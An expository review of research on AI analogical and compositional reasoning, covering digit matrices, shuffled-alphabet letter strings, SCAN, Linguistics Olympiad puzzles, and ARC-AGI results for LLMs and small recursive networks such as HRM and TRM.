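In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave similar puzzles to GPT-3, which had no training on the task. Their new text puzzles, the Digit Matrices, are based on the rules of Raven's test. Each cell contains one or more digits in brackets. The digits may stay the same along a row, increase or decrease by a fixed step, or appear in a different order in each row. In other puzzles, one cell in a row combines the digits of the other two. GPT-3 received the puzzles without instructions or worked examples.

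Forty university students attempted the same kinds of puzzle. GPT-3 beat their average on every type, both when it wrote the answer and when it chose from a list. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times the students' when writing and 6.3 times when choosing. The students varied widely, and the best of them made no mistakes. GPT-3 also tended to do worse on the puzzles the students found hard, such as those that combined several different rules.

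Nobody had published these puzzles before, so GPT-3 can't have memorised their answers. The Wild Relation Network needed over a million matrices to learn the task and GPT-3 needed none, which supports the view that LLMs differ from task-trained networks. However, GPT-3 had an easier job in one respect, because the text version already separates the objects and their size, shade and shape, which the solver of a picture puzzle must work out. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that people make errors at similar rates on the Digit Matrices and on Raven's pictures, which suggests that the reasoning is much the same. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) is more cautious and says only that the text version "(arguably)" keeps the demands of the original.

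Text also helps task-trained networks. Li's text-processing network scored 92.6% on familiar rules, while two networks that worked from the pictures scored under 60%. So part of the difference between GPT-3 and the Wild Relation Network probably comes from the format of the puzzles.

Webb and colleagues ran a second test with letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invented to study how people see similarities between situations. The solver sees one string of letters change into another and has to change a third string in the same way. Some puzzles required the solver to generalize further. For example, if "a b c" becomes "a b d", the expected answer for "cold cool warm" is "cold cool hot". GPT-3 again did better overall than the students (57 this time), mostly because of its lead on the simplest puzzles.

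### The same puzzle in a shuffled alphabet

Letter-string analogies had been on the web for years, so GPT-3 might have learned from similar ones. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested this by changing the order of the alphabet. Here is a simple puzzle in the ordinary alphabet and in theirs:

```
Ordinary alphabet:  abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz
abcd → abce
ijkl → ?

Shuffled alphabet:  xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse
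xylk → xylw
tnjr → ?
```

In both cases, the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet. The letter after l is m, so the first answer is ijkm. In the shuffled alphabet, the letter after r is q, so the second answer is tnjq. A solver who mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet would write tnjs. Hodel and West also made a harder version in which the last letter moves two places forward in the shuffled alphabet, so xylk becomes xylb and tnjr becomes tnja.

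On this harder version, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles in four of the six categories. It did well only at deleting a repeated letter and putting letters back in order, two categories where the answer uses only letters already in the puzzle. In the human experiment, 121 students did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the originals, although Webb had predicted beforehand that people would also find the altered ones much harder.

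Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger study in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moving between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet and, in some puzzles, replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest type of puzzle, averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75.4%, GPT-3 solved 48.8% and GPT-4 solved 45.2%. People did equally well with every alphabet, but the models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar. Both people and models did badly on more complex puzzles. With one added complication, such as reversed or doubled letters, people solved 35.8% and GPT-3 solved 33.3%.

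Lewis and Mitchell also altered the Digit Matrices in two ways, with very different results:

| Version of the matrix | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Blank in a random cell | 77.1% | 47.7% |

Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference, so GPT-4 was not relying on familiarity with particular digits. Moving the blank lowered its accuracy sharply, even though GPT-4 could say where the blank was when asked. A likely explanation is that language models are trained to predict the next item in a text, which is the answer only when the blank comes last. When the blank is in the middle, the model also has to use what comes after it. This is a weakness, because the rules are the same wherever the blank is. But it is less severe than the Wild Relation Network's failure, which brought its accuracy down nearly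 to chance. GPT-4 still solved nearly half the puzzles, and it had to write its own answers, which guessing would almost never get right.

### Was the problem counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabets tested the wrong skill. In their view, a solver must convert each letter to its position in the new alphabet, and language models were known to be bad at counting. They gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being asked, it typically used code to look up the positions, so that xylk became 0, 1, 2, 3 (counting from zero). It then worked out what had changed and applied the same change to the other string.

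With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people. It did equally well on a freshly shuffled alphabet, which couldn't have been in its training data. It still missed 50 of the 120 puzzles. On 23 of those, it followed a different rule that also fitted the example, such as swapping two letters where the intended rule was to sort them. In one category it missed nine out of ten, and on those nine it did not use code to check how far apart the letters were.

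Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They point out that solving the puzzle above requires knowing only that q follows r in the shuffled alphabet, not that r is the twelfth letter. When they asked GPT-4 directly for the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, it was always right. Counting also can't explain why GPT-4 did much worse when the blank moved, since that change requires no counting.

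Another problem is that the prompt in the version without code told GPT-4 to give only its answer. In the version with code, GPT-4 could write out its reasoning at length, and it usually did. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the improvement came from the code, the written reasoning or both.

The code counts as outside help in the sense that somebody attached a tool to the model. But the tool contained nothing about analogies, and GPT-4 decided when to use it, wrote the code and found the rule. The same tool wouldn't help the Wild Relation Network, which can't write code. The reply therefore gives good support to the claim that GPT-4 could reason about an alphabet it hadn't seen before, provided it had a tool and room to work. It doesn't support the original claim that GPT-3 could solve new analogies directly, with no help, because GPT-3 mostly failed on the shuffled alphabet,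 while people needed no code for it.

### Reasoning models and matrices as pictures

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are long out of date, but *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* still cited their results in May 2026 as evidence that language models do significantly worse on small variations such as shuffled alphabets. Neither side of the exchange tested reasoning models, which Lewis and Mitchell left for future work. GPT-4 did well when it could write out its working and run code. Reasoning models always write out their working, so they may well do better than the older models did, but this is a guess.

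The evidence on matrices is more direct. Camposampiero and colleagues made the text version of I-RAVEN harder by lengthening the rows from three cells to ten and widening the range of values from 10 to 1,000. They tested GPT-4 and two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1. The table shows how many puzzles each model solved and how often it got an attribute right when the rule involved adding or subtracting.

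| Model | Puzzles, original | Puzzles, harder | Arithmetic, original | Arithmetic, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.2% | 76.6% | 73.6% | 8.4% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 92.6% | 80.6% | 86.1% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 82.8% | 74.8% | 65.8% |

The researchers helped GPT-4 by asking it about each attribute separately and taking a majority vote over seven attempts, which came to 21 prompts per puzzle. The reasoning models got one prompt and broke the problem down themselves, with o3-mini writing over 19,000 tokens per puzzle on the harder set.

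The reasoning models performed far better on the wider range of values than the Wild Relation Network did on new shades. But the two tests are not equivalent, because the network had never received any input from the upper half of the scale, while the text that LLMs train on is full of numbers up to 1,000.

The models did fail when Camposampiero and colleagues made two other changes to the puzzles at once. They added ten meaningless random numbers to every cell and, to imitate uncertain vision, replaced each real value with three possible values and their probabilities. Either change alone lowered the scores only moderately. With both, o3-mini's score fell from 81.0% to 17.0% and R1's to about 23%, not far above guessing. A puzzle in this form is a very long list of numbers, and there are no human scores for comparison, so it's hard to say how much of the failure is due to poor reasoning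 and how much to the difficulty of the puzzles.

Models in early 2026 still had trouble with actual images. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on matrix puzzles presented as images and as text. Each cell in the text puzzles is a string of characters, and the rules concern properties such as its length or number of vowels. Nine people averaged 43.0% on the text puzzles when choosing from a list, while GPT-5 scored 54.0% and Grok 4 Fast, without its reasoning mode, scored 69.0%. People did better than the models on images, averaging 81.4% in earlier research, and the models did worse on images than on text.

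Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the difficulty with pictures comes from the models, not the task. Their general point is convincing, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using pictures, because the text puzzles were not translations of the picture puzzles and used different rules. The pictures also came from the original RAVEN set, which has the faulty answer choices. That fault can't explain the low scores, because exploiting it would have raised a model's score.

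Longer reasoning didn't always help either. When Haznitrama and colleagues turned off reasoning in four models, their scores on the multiple-choice text puzzles went up. The researchers read the models' working and found that the models often passed over a simple rule in favour of an elaborate one, or described patterns that weren't there. The LLMs of early 2026 still did best on a matrix when somebody had already turned the picture into text, an advantage that Webb and colleagues noted in 2022.

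## Invented commands and unfamiliar languages

Language puzzles are already text, so an LLM can read them without conversion. They also test the ability to combine known parts in new ways, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack. For example, someone who learns the invented verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice" and "walk and dax".

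### The SCAN commands

Lake and Baroni turned this idea into a test called SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). SCAN has 20,910 commands made from 13 English words. Each command has one correct answer, which is a sequence built from six possible actions.

```
jump                         JUMP
jump twice                   JUMP JUMP
jump left                    LTURN JUMP
jump around left             LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP
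jump twice after walk left   LTURN WALK JUMP JUMP
```

In the last command, "after" reverses the order, so the answer starts with "walk left" (a left turn and a step) and ends with the two jumps.

Lake and Baroni started with random weights and trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time. They tried 180 designs and split the commands into training and test sets in three ways. The table shows the best design's average for each split.

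| What was new in the test commands | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing systematic (a random fifth of all commands) | 99.8% |
| Answers of 24 to 48 actions, after training on answers of up to 22 | 20.8% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

One network trained on only 4% of the commands, or about 840, got about 93% of the others right. But the networks mostly failed when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. In the new-verb test, they had been trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and plain "jump", but could not carry out "jump twice".

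The networks did much better when the held-out command was "turn left" (90.3%). The left-turn action also occurs in the answers to "walk left", "jump left" and many other commands, so the networks had been trained to produce it in combinations. They still made strange mistakes, and one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

The new-verb test is arguably unfair. People know that "jump" is a verb like "walk", but to an untrained network it is an arbitrary symbol that has only ever appeared alone. Lake and Baroni acknowledged this and added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. With eight of them, the best network got 38.3% of the rest right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. It could learn the pattern, but it needed far more examples than a person would. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that SCAN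 does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Convolutional networks, a different design, later did better, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

The longer-sequence test is harder to dismiss, because every word appears in many combinations in the training commands. Some of the failures came from the network ending its answer too early. But when Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce an answer of the right length, it still got only 60.2% right.

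### A prompt that splits the command

In 2022, an LLM nearly solved the longer-sequence test with no training on it. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a version of GPT-3 called code-davinci-002 two kinds of prompt. The first contained eight examples of how to split a long command into a series of shorter ones. Given "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model should list:

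```
look right
look around right
look around right thrice
walk twice
```

The second prompt contained 14 commands, each with its translation and the steps used to reach it. The model first translated "look right", and that answer was added to the prompt. The model then translated "look around right", for which it only had to repeat the previous answer four times. It continued this way until it reached the full command.

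For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also gave models the 14 translations with no splitting, both with and without the working:

| Prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 0.4% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| With working | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| With working and splitting | 60.7% | 76.0% | 99.7% |

Zhou and colleagues did much of the generalising themselves when they wrote the prompt. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) points out that a grammar of only 20 rules generates all the SCAN commands, which is why eight examples of splitting are enough. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translations to cover the meaning of every command, and they worked out how to divide a command and in what order to solve the parts. They also let the model write "LOOK" * 2 in place of LOOK LOOK and had a script expand the result,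 so the model never had to write out 48 actions.

Still, the model contributed to the result. The short notation was in all three prompts, so it can't explain the rise from 16% to 99.7%. The recurrent networks' 16,990 training commands also illustrated every rule, but the networks did not learn to apply those rules to longer commands. The weakest model in the table got only 60.7% with the same instructions as the strongest, so following them takes some skill. Memorisation is also a poor explanation. SCAN's answers had been online for years, but a model that had memorised them should have done well with the plainer prompts too.

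The experiment therefore shows that an LLM could reliably apply rules to longer cases once it was given the rules and the method, but not that it could find either by itself. In Chollet's terms, the prompt supplied a large prior.

### Learning to learn new words

Lake and Baroni had suggested a different remedy in 2017: meta-learning, or training a network on many tasks governed by similar rules so that it would have to learn how to learn. They tried it on a larger scale in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), beginning with an experiment on people.

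Twenty-five participants learned a tiny made-up language whose words stand for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. Here are some examples of what the words do:

```
dax               RED
wif               GREEN
lug               BLUE
dax fep           RED RED RED
wif blicket dax   GREEN RED GREEN
dax kiki lug      BLUE RED
```

"Fep" triples the colour before it, "blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, and "kiki" swaps the parts on either side of it. The participants then had to work out new combinations. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", for instance, "kiki" moves the blue circle to the front, giving BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. Participants saw 14 examples and answered 10 questions, 80.7% of them correctly.

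Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to do the same task. It had about 1.4 million weights, and the training went as follows:

1. A program invents a language at random. It assigns four words to colours and gives three other words random rules for arranging them.
2. The program uses this language to produce 14 examples and 10 questions.
3. The network receives the examples together with a question, and outputs a sequence of colours.
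4. The training algorithm compares this output with the target and adjusts the weights.
5. The program moves on to another language, in which the same words have new meanings.

Memorising the meaning of "dax" does not help the network, because the word may mean red in one language and triple something in the next. To reduce its error across all the languages, the network has to infer what the words mean from the examples in the input. After training the network on 100,000 invented languages, the researchers froze its weights and gave it the participants' language for the first time.

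The best of ten training runs produced a network that answered every question correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers according to their probability, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the human figure, and made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people. Lake and Baroni had built in part of this resemblance by putting typical human errors into the training targets, at roughly the rates they had observed, so the perfect score is better evidence of what meta-learning can do.

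On SCAN's new-verb test, a transformer trained in the usual way got 99.27% of the answers wrong. With meta-learning, in which the meanings of the words kept changing during training, the error rate fell to 0.22%. On the longer-sequence test, the meta-trained network got every answer wrong. Its training in the SCAN experiments had included learning new words but not producing longer answers. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works only when the new task resembles the tasks in training.

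This network had never learned to predict ordinary text, yet it could pick up new words from examples and combine them. Like the Adaptive Agent, it suggests that this flexibility comes from training on a wide range of tasks rather than from language modelling. LLMs may gain it the same way. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that the ability to combine new concepts from a prompt also emerges in LLMs trained on large amounts of text. One suggested explanation is that predicting text at a large enough scale is itself a kind of meta-learning, because a system can predict some passages only if it can pick up a new idea from what came earlier.

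If that is right, the two systems differ in where their breadth comes from. Lake and Baroni wrote the program that invents the languages, and they knew what the test would look like. The test's words and rules were new to the network but of a kind the developers knew, which is the weaker sort of novelty on Chollet's scale. The language model learned from internet text, which nobody designed to prepare a model for coloured circles. The small network also cannot be used for anything else, since it accepts only eight words and produces only six symbols.

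### Puzzles from the Linguistics Olympiad

Real languages are a harder test, because their rules are messier and nobody has supplied a generator for them. In the Linguistics Olympiads, competitions for high-school students, the most common type of puzzle gives a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations and asks for translations of new ones. Şahin, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2020), in *PuzzLing Machines*, collected 96 such puzzles in 81 languages. One is about Chickasaw, a Native American language. These are four of its seven examples:

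```
Ofi'at kowi'ã lhiyohli    The dog chases the cat.
Lhiyohlili                I chase her/him.
Ihooat hattakã hollo      The woman loves the man.
Ofi'at shoha              The dog stinks.
```

"The man loves the woman" is "Hattakat ihooã hollo". In the examples, the subject comes first and ends in "-at", the object comes second and ends in "-ã", and the verb comes last. "Hattak" means "man" and "ihoo" means "woman". "I love her/him" is "Holloli", because "-li" at the end of a verb means "I", as in the second example.

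In 2020, no program that Şahin and colleagues tried could do this reliably. They trained each one on the examples in a puzzle, about 16 on average, and counted the translations that matched the official answer exactly. The best, an older statistical translation program, got 3.4% right when translating into English. A transformer trained from scratch got 1.3%, and adding RoBERTa, a network already trained on a large amount of English text, raised this only to 1.4%.

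All six of the transformer's answers to the Chickasaw puzzle were copies of sentences from the examples. For "The man loves the woman", it gave the Chickasaw for "The woman loves the man". Şahin and colleagues credit the transformer with having learned the Chickasaw word endings because its translations into Chickasaw used them correctly, but the copying looks more like memorisation than a grasp of the endings.

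LLMs have done far better. On the leaderboard of UKP Lab's *PuzzLing Machines 1.0*, ChatGPT scored 22.8% in December 2022, within days of its release. *DUET* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with downloadable weights on 81 of the puzzles, after fixing some wrong answers and missing hints. Gemma 4 got 66.9% of the translations exactly right, Qwen 3.6 got 53.9% and GPT-oss got 51.3%. These scores aren't strictly comparable with those of 2020 because of the fixes, but the fixes can't account for such a large difference.

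Sixteen sentences are too few to train a network from scratch. It would be fairer to compare the LLMs with a network meta-trained on thousands of invented languages with realistic grammars, but none of these studies includes such a network.

### Contestants, experts and models

The UK Linguistics Olympiad publishes contestants' average scores, which makes a comparison with people possible. Majmudar, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Rosetta to Match-Up*, gave 16 of its translation puzzles to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the best models available in October 2025. Two high-school students with a strong record in such competitions also solved puzzles from the set. Averaged over four groups of topics, the scores were:

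| Puzzles | Contestants | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 60.5% | 86.9% | 87.9% | 90.8% |
| Harder | 37.5% | 70.0% | 81.0% | 93.6% |

Both models comfortably beat the average contestant but were well behind the experts on the harder puzzles. Stronger models have since replaced both.

Majmudar and colleagues then shuffled the puzzles' translations, so that the solver had to match each sentence with its meaning. On the harder puzzles, the experts averaged 75%, Gemini 65% and GPT-5 only 21%. The scores were erratic, because one wrong match tends to cause others and most solvers got either everything or almost nothing right. In one group, Gemini scored 16% on the easier puzzles and 100% on the harder ones. With two puzzles per group, these averages are a rough guide at best.

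### Do the models already know the languages?

Olympiad organisers choose obscure languages so that no contestant has an advantage. Of the 206 languages in the UK competition's puzzles from 2010 to 2025, 186 appear only once. *UNVEILING* (2025) starts from the expectation that LLMs won't have encountered such languages in training either. But LLMs train on so much text that they may have encountered languages unfamiliar to the contestants.

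Majmudar and Filatova (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, found signs that prior knowledge helps. OpenAI's o1 got perfect scores on 19 of the UK puzzles they tested, and the languages were mostly well-documented ones such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish. It did badly on Ngkolmpu, which about a hundred people speak. Puzzle difficulty may also explain this pattern, since 15 of the 19 puzzles came from the three easiest of the competition's five levels, and the Ngkolmpu puzzle was an advanced one.

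The puzzle on Afrihili, an invented language intended for use across Africa, helps separate the two explanations. Afrihili has a regular grammar and very few texts. Contestants found the puzzle easy, averaging 89%, while o1 scored 48% and Claude Opus, an earlier model, scored 31%. This is only one puzzle, but difficulty can't be the whole reason for the models' poor results on it.

People also scored higher than o1 on the hardest puzzles about unfamiliar writing systems, 45.2% to 24.5%. But o1 received those puzzles as images, so the problem may have been with vision, as it was with matrix puzzles.

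A more direct test is to remove information that the solver needs. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, did this with 53 UK puzzles. In one about Pali, the ancient language of many Buddhist scriptures, the word "hoti" ("is") occurs in just one example. Without that example, a solver who doesn't know Pali can't answer the two questions that depend on the word. In 46 of the puzzles, at least one example was indispensable in this way. Majmudar and Filatova deleted such examples and told three leading LLMs to decline to answer when they lacked enough information. The models rarely declined and often still gave the right answer.

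Some of those answers could be legitimate, because the test treats a word as lost if its exact form is gone, and a solver can sometimes reconstruct that form from related words elsewhere in the puzzle. For a word like "hoti", prior knowledge is the more likely source. These results show that models use such knowledge when they have it, but don't show that they would fail without it.

To find that out, researchers disguise the language, much as others scrambled the alphabet in letter-string puzzles. Khouja and colleagues built *LINGOLY-TOO* by systematically respelling the UK puzzles. Wang and colleagues also respelled their puzzles, consistently replacing each vowel in a language with another vowel and each consonant with another consonant, and left the English unchanged. The patterns in the examples survive, but the words no longer match anything in the training data.

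| Model | Original spelling | Disguised spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 66.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 53.9% | 38.3% |
| GPT-oss | 51.3% | 28.8% |

The models lost between 29% and 44% of their original scores. This loss probably overestimates how much of their scores came from knowing the languages, because the disguise also removes clues that any solver could use. Majmudar and colleagues' two experts looked for names, such as "Meeri" for Mary in a puzzle about Gilbertese, a language of the Pacific, and respelling hides these names. It also makes natural sound changes look arbitrary. In Wembawemba, an Australian language, one ending is "-buk" after "m" and "-guk" after "ng". This makes sense to someone who says the words aloud, because "m" and "b" both use the lips and "ng" and "g" both use the back of the tongue. If other consonants replace them, the solver has to learn each pairing separately.

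LLMs may also do worse on disguised words because they process text in fragments, and unfamiliar spellings break up in unhelpful places. When Wang and colleagues added a list of likely ways to divide each word into meaningful parts, Gemma 4's score on the disguised puzzles rose from 47.4% to 51.1%. They did not test people on the disguised puzzles, so it is unknown how much the disguise would lower human scores.

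Even so, the lowest score on the disguised puzzles, 28.8%, is more than eight times the best result of 2020. The LLMs had probably learned from other languages what a grammar can look like, including case endings, verb-final sentences and pronouns attached to verbs, while the programs of 2020 started with almost none of this knowledge. Knowledge of the particular languages can't explain the difference unless the models recognised them through the disguise.

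## Grid puzzles solved from a few examples: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

A puzzle from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) usually gives solvers about three pairs of coloured grids to learn from, compared with about 16 sentences in the Linguistics Olympiad puzzles. François Chollet published the first set, now known as ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 alongside his measure of intelligence. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. Both LLMs and very small task-trained networks have attempted these puzzles, which allows a more direct comparison than most tests do.

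### The puzzles and the scoring

In its guide for developers, ARC Prize uses this miniature task:

```
Example 1       Example 2       Example 3       Test
1 0     1 1     0 0     4 4     0 0     6 6     0 0     ? ?
0 0  →  1 1     4 0  →  4 4     6 0  →  6 6     0 8  →  ? ?
```

Each number stands for a colour, with 0 as the background. The rule is to fill the grid with the colour of its one coloured cell, so the answer is four 8s. The examples contain no 8 and no coloured cell in the bottom right corner, so a solver can't look up a matching case. Real tasks use up to ten colours and grids of up to 30×30 cells, and their rules are much harder to find.

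An answer counts only if its size and every cell are right. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid, which helps when the examples fit more than one rule. Some tasks have several test grids, and on ARC-AGI-2 a solver that gets one of two right earns half the credit for the task.

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks, 120 public evaluation tasks and 240 hidden tasks. Anyone can download the public tasks and train on them. Half of the hidden tasks are "semi-private". They aren't online, but ARC Prize has to send them to companies' servers to test commercial models, so it can't guarantee that they stay secret. The other half are fully private, and ARC Prize uses them only to test programs that run offline in its annual competition.

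People can solve these tasks. Chollet and colleagues report that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, two to ten members of the public tried each task, and the set includes only tasks that at least two of them solved.

### From zero to 98.5%

In the first ARC competition, in 2020, no program that relied on deep learning scored above 1%. GPT-3 solved none of the public evaluation tasks when researchers simply put them in a prompt, and GPT-4o solved about 5% four years later.

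Scores jumped with the arrival of reasoning models. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training tasks. Those tasks are intended for training, but they exposed o3 to the format and to similar rules before the test.

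ARC-AGI-2 was meant to be hard for reasoning models, and they scored poorly at first. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models of mid-2025. By the end of that year, the company Poetiq had reached 75% on the public tasks with a harness around GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). In ARC Prize's table of results, Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries in the table have the same score, 98.5%. The hidden set has only 100 tasks, so all ten may be failing the same one or two.

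Some LLMs still score poorly, however. In the same table, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, tested in October 2026, scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores also depend heavily on the amount of reasoning. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights, scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at a very high reasoning setting and 22.8% with the same weights at a low one.

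### How two small networks solve ARC tasks

In June 2025, Sapient, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It had 27 million weights, far fewer than any LLM, and was not trained on text. Sapient reported that it solved 41% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 tasks. The result attracted a lot of attention because it seemed to show that a well-designed model could do without most of an LLM's size and training data.

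HRM works as follows:

1. A program makes up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by rotating it, mirroring it or swapping its colours. This is called augmentation. If the program changed every 1 in the miniature task to a 7, the first example would show one 7 becoming four 7s.
2. The program splits each copy into separate pairs of grids. It labels every pair with an identity code, which specifies the puzzle and the alteration.
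3. During training, the network receives one input grid and its code. It produces a draft of the output grid, along with a score for whether to stop or continue. If it continues, it revises the draft in another round. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the drafts closer to the right output.
4. For the test, the network receives the test grid from each altered copy, with that copy's code. The program undoes the alteration in each answer and then takes a vote, so the most common answers win.

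The network gets one grid at a time, whereas a person or an LLM sees a puzzle's examples together. A single grid doesn't reveal the rule, so the code has to supply it. Each code has its own list of adjustable numbers. Training on a puzzle's examples changes these numbers until they make the network apply that puzzle's rule.

Within each round, HRM alternates between two modules, a slow one that Sapient compares to planning and a fast one for details. Sapient justified this structure with arguments about the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau found the structure unnecessary and replaced it with a single network of two layers and 7 million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) that did so well at Sudoku. TRM keeps track of the question $x$, its current answer $y$ and a set of working notes $z$. In the standard setting, it updates the notes six times and then the answer once:

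$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z) \quad \text{(six times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z)$$

It does this three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. TRM uses the same small network $f$ throughout, so it can carry out a long computation with few weights. The rest of its method, including the altered copies, the codes and the vote, comes from HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than those of several much larger LLMs of the time.

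### Where the accuracy comes from

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes an independent test of HRM. The model scored 32% on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, at $1.48 per task. It scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress. The drop from 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks to 32% on the semi-private ones was fairly large, but nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. ARC Prize thought a network overfitted to the public tasks could have fallen to 10% or less.

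The team then changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size kept the score within about five points of HRM's, so the brain-inspired design contributed little. Refinement contributed much more, since allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points and allowing eight rounds instead of one doubled the score.

Most of this benefit came from refining during training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained without refinement, even when both had to answer in a single round. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found something similar in a version of TRM that ARC Prize had trained. Its accuracy on the public evaluation tasks was already 38.25% after the first step of recursion and rose to only 40.5% by the end. So, at least on ARC-AGI-1,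 these networks mostly get the answer at once or not at all, rather than reasoning their way to it step by step.

The altered copies helped too, though HRM came close to its best score with only about 300 per puzzle. Roye-Azar and colleagues measured the effect of the vote on TRM, which solved 40% of the tasks with 1,000 altered versions of each test grid and 29.25% with only the original.

ARC Prize's most important experiment tested whether HRM had learned general skills from puzzles outside the evaluation set. HRM had trained on the examples from 960 puzzles: 400 from ARC's public training set, 160 from a similar collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation puzzles. Using the evaluation puzzles' examples was fair, because every solver gets them and the network never received the answers to the test grids. When ARC Prize trained the network on those examples alone, without the other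 560 puzzles, it still scored 31%.

ARC Prize concluded that HRM owes most of its performance to training on the very puzzles it has to answer. The 400 evaluation puzzles could still have helped each other, though. CompressARC, the 76,000-weight network that trains on one puzzle at a time, gives a rough idea of how a network does without any such help:

| Network | Examples it trained on | ARC-AGI-1 |
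|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Only the puzzle it is answering | about 20% |
| HRM | The 400 evaluation puzzles | 31% |
| HRM | The 400 evaluation puzzles and 560 others | 41% |

ARC Prize expects that HRM's score would fall to about CompressARC's level if it trained on each puzzle separately. If so, about half of HRM's 41% comes from training on other puzzles, which is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's description of the transfer between puzzles as limited. The two networks have very different designs, so the comparison is only suggestive until somebody trains HRM that way.

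### The wrong identity code

Roye-Azar and colleagues also replaced each puzzle's identity code with either a random code or a blank one, leaving the test grids and TRM's weights unchanged. Accuracy fell from 40% to zero in both cases.

This does not prove that the network merely looks up memorised answers. In the miniature task, the test input is a grid with an 8 in one corner. Without the three examples, nobody could know whether to fill the grid with 8s, move the 8 or delete it. TRM gets the examples only through training, and the code is its only link to what it learned from them. Removing the code or swapping in another puzzle's code is therefore like giving a person the test input with no examples or with the wrong ones.

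Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that each puzzle's code works as a key to a small program for that puzzle, which the shared network then carries out, although they did not look inside the network to confirm this. The trained network can't start on a new puzzle because it has no code for it. An LLM can read the new puzzle's examples in its prompt, but HRM and TRM have to train again, which is why ARC Prize's test of HRM on 100 hidden tasks took more than nine hours.

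### Training on one puzzle

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu took this approach to its extreme with CompressARC. ARC Prize says it is based on minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of data is the one that allows the shortest full description of it.

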